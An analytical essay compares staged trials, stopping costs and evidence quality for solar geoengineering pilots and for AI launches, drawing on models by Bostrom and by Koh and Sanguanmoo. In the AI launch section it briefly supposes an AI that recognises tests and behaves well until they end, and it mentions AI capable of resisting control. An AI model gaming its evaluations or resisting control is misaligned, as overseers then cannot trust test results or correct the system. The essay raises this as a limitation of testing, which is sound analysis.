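Suppose a measure has equal chances of gaining 10 and losing 14. Its expected value is −2, so people should reject it if it would be permanent. Now suppose they can first run a trial that costs 1, reveals the result before the loss occurs and lets them stop for free. The expected value becomes

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = +4

If people come to depend on the measure during the trial and stopping costs 12, the expected value is

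0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 − 1 = −2

The trial is then no better than adopting the measure permanently, and worse than doing nothing. The break-even stopping cost is 8.

Few trials are that informative. If the trial gives the right answer only 80% of the time, it is worth 1.6 when stopping is free, and the break-even stopping cost falls from 8 to 3.2. If it is right less than two-thirds of the time, it isn't worth running even when stopping is free. Unclear evidence and high stopping costs therefore make each other worse, because people incur the cost of stopping measures that were working and keep some that weren't.

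Even a perfect trial that can be stopped without loss can fail if nobody acts on the result. In this example, the trial loses value on average if the chance that people would stop after bad news is less than about 43%. No trial helps if the trial itself can cause the loss of 14. Before calling a measure reversible, people should know what evidence would lead to stopping it, who could stop it, what would be lost by stopping, and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

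### Starting solar geoengineering in small steps

A small geoengineering programme can be stopped with little harm. In *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) describe how such a programme might begin. They work for Stardust, a company developing a system for stratospheric aerosol injection, so they have an interest in making the technology look manageable. Their main requirement is *controllability*, meaning operators can produce a predicted amount of reflection, measure it and adjust it within about a month.

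The first pilot would change the flow of energy into and out of the planet by much less than 0.1%. Operators would measure the particles directly and calculate how much sunlight they reflect, to within about 10%. A second pilot, at roughly 0.1%, would be large enough for instruments to detect the change in the planet's energy balance. This change is about as large as the swing in the sun's 11-year cycle, and a tenth of what Waxman and colleagues think would cancel all the greenhouse warming since 1850. Stopping at this stage would bring back only about 0.1°C of warming, well within the safe masking levels.

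For a bigger programme, Waxman and colleagues require a controlled phase-out of several years to a decade. Under Parker and Irvine's limit, a decade-long phase-out could remove only 0.2°C of cooling.

The proposal contains numerical limits that could serve as triggers for stopping. For example, the particles should not warm the tropical lower stratosphere by more than 1.5°C or change the average thickness of the ozone layer by more than about 0.3%. The ozone limit is slightly below what scientists can currently detect in ozone trends, so a programme might cross it without anybody knowing.

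Effects on rainfall are even harder to detect. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that natural variation can hide regional effects for years or even decades. People might blame the programme for a drought that would have happened anyway, or fail to notice one that it caused. The company responds by relying on measurements of particles and reflected sunlight, which are much more precise. Those measurements show whether the equipment works as designed, but not whether farmers will get the rain they need.

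Stopping therefore becomes riskier before the most important evidence arrives. A pilot could show that the particles clump together, damage ozone or drift to the wrong latitudes, but it could show very little about the monsoon. A programme large enough to do so may be dangerous to stop. Supporters of non-use have made much the same point, and the company's researchers concede that small experiments can't determine how the climate would respond.

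The proposal leaves deployment decisions to governments without specifying which governments. One reasonable rule would require the participating countries to approve each expansion, so that the programme stays at its current size if results are unclear. Keeping it at that size avoids a sudden stop, but it isn't a neutral default, because the planet keeps warming while emissions continue.

Even a programme that works perfectly needs a way to end. *Peak-shaving* means using geoengineering temporarily to hold warming below some threshold until carbon dioxide falls. *The Geoengineering Put* cites a version by David Keith and Douglas MacMartin, with early, moderate deployment and cooperative governments. Hornigold and Allen (2021), in *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies*, give a simple rule for how long such a programme must last:

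duration = 4 × greatest cooling / rate of warming at the start

If the planet is warming at 0.25°C per decade, a cooling programme that holds a 2°C peak down to 1.5°C would last 80 years (4 × 0.5 / 0.025). This calculation assumes that emissions start falling when the programme begins and keep falling at the same rate until people are removing large amounts of carbon dioxide. If the planet then cools only half as fast as it warmed, the programme would last 120 years.

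Hornigold and Allen conclude that a substantial cooling programme would have to run for centuries unless tens of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide were removed each year. According to Waxman and colleagues, engineered removal from the air currently amounts to about 100,000 tonnes a year. In Hornigold and Allen's scenarios, the need for cooling peaks when net emissions reach zero, so stopping would do more and more harm until then. Such a programme could hardly be called temporary, and a review in its fifth year would be much more useful than one in its fiftieth, because stopping would do less harm.

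### Launching AI according to test results

A developer can test an AI before launching it, when stopping still causes relatively little disruption. In one version of Bostrom's model, the developer uses test results to decide whether to launch or wait, instead of following a fixed launch date. The developer initially considers it equally likely that the system has a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of causing a catastrophe. Safety work gradually lowers the true risk, and the developer runs a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one time in five.

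These tests are good at exposing terrible systems. If the developer runs one before making any improvements, a pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure raises it to about 80%. The tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time. Even if the system didn't change between tests, ten passes in a row would favour the lower figure by only about three to one, and improvements between tests make the two harder to tell apart. The tests therefore give little help to anyone who would launch at 10% but not at 20%.

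In this model, the developer decides when to launch based on its updated estimate of the risk. It launches once further safety work and testing would do less good than the delay would do harm, and keeps working if the results are unclear. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, this means launching within a year or two of having the system ready, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. If the developer stops before launch, it loses some of its lead, and people die whom the AI might have saved in the meantime. After a launch, stopping may be impossible, so the system has to pass its most important tests before anyone can see how it behaves in the world.

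Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker who always follows the policy, but he notes that testing is valuable only if real decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. A company that has spent billions on a system and expects a rival to launch next month has a strong incentive to explain away a failed test. A government could let outside evaluators run the tests and give a regulator the power to block the launch. Somebody would then be more likely to stop a bad system, but the tests wouldn't be more accurate.

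Another problem is that the model assumes each test is a new chance to catch a dangerous system. An AI that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would pass every time, and the developer would grow more confident with each pass without learning whether the system was safe.

### A speed limit for AI

Companies usually release AI as a series of improved systems, so a policy designed for one big launch doesn't fit very well. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that a company scales up gradually. People learn about its dangers by scaling it up, which reveals new effects, and by waiting, since some harms take time to appear at any given scale. Scaling up is risky because nobody in the model can scale the technology back down, but waiting delays the benefits.

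The company developing the technology cares less about the harms than society does, or gains more from success, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator changes the cap as evidence arrives. To choose the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the company with only the information the regulator has.

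Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule in their model offers a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is. A company with no extra information will expand up to the cap, which is what the regulator would have chosen. If a company stops short of the cap even though it is keener to expand than society is, it has probably seen a warning sign or expects to learn something by waiting, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't have to find out what the company knows.

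Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. This is useful because a company that expects a rule to be replaced may change its behaviour to influence the next one.

In this scheme, the regulator can stop the expansion based on the available evidence. Unclear evidence neither freezes nor lifts the cap, so the regulator has to judge whether people would learn enough from the next step to justify making it permanent. Stopping gives up the benefits of further expansion but leaves the technology at the level it has reached, so the systems already in use remain dangerous, as in Gan's model of a pause.

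In the proof, "worst case" covers only the company's knowledge and motives. The regulator still averages over good and bad outcomes using its own beliefs. If it badly underestimates the chance of a catastrophe, the cap will be too loose and the guarantee won't help. The model also doesn't include a foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it.

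They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have since taught people a great deal without doing significant harm. That is a fair judgment of those systems, but their record is weaker evidence about the next ones, particularly if the danger appears only when an AI becomes capable enough to resist control.

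### Measures that reduce both dangers

Some measures would make people safer whether or not they chose geoengineering or an AI pause. Cutting emissions reduces extreme warming if nobody deploys geoengineering, and reduces the warming that geoengineering has to mask if somebody does. By Hornigold and Allen's rule, halving the peak warming that a programme has to mask also halves how long it must run, from 80 years to 40 in the earlier example. That leaves less time for something to go wrong and means less damage if it does.

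Cutting emissions creates risks too. Quickly closing coal plants reduces the particles that cool the planet, so it could speed up warming for a while, as cleaner ship fuel probably did on a small scale. Some of the investment may also prove unnecessary. Both problems matter, but neither looks capable of causing a catastrophe comparable to extreme warming. Removing tens of billions of tonnes of carbon a year is less certain to be safe, because growing plants for it on that scale could take a lot of land away from food production.

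In the AI case, the best candidate is pandemic defence that doesn't depend on advanced AI, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and spare vaccine factories. In the earlier example, launching AI carries a 10% risk of losing control and raises the yearly pandemic hazard from 0.1% to 0.5% for ten years. Suppose the risk of losing control falls by a tenth with each year of delay. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe with existing defences and with defences that halve both pandemic hazards.

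| | Launch now | Launch after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing defences | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Better defences | 12.2% | 6.3% |

The defences help in both columns, so people who disagree about the pause could still agree to build them. Medical progress could also help by making delay less deadly. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will soon drop by 90% without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer AI with a lower risk of death than they would face by waiting ten years now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if advanced AI is still decades away, so the prospect is of limited use to anyone deciding about a pause today.

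Pandemic defence needs the same scrutiny as any other precaution. Ventilation can't start an outbreak, but some researchers prepare for pandemics by making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. Before the launch in this example, better defences remove a hazard of 0.05% a year. A research programme with a yearly chance above 0.05% of causing an equally bad pandemic would more than cancel that benefit. Monitoring for outbreaks can also give officials new surveillance powers.

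Better defences could also tempt people to take more risk elsewhere. A government that had planned to wait ten years with existing defences would face a 9.1% chance of catastrophe. If the new defences reassured it enough to launch immediately, the chance would be 12.2%.
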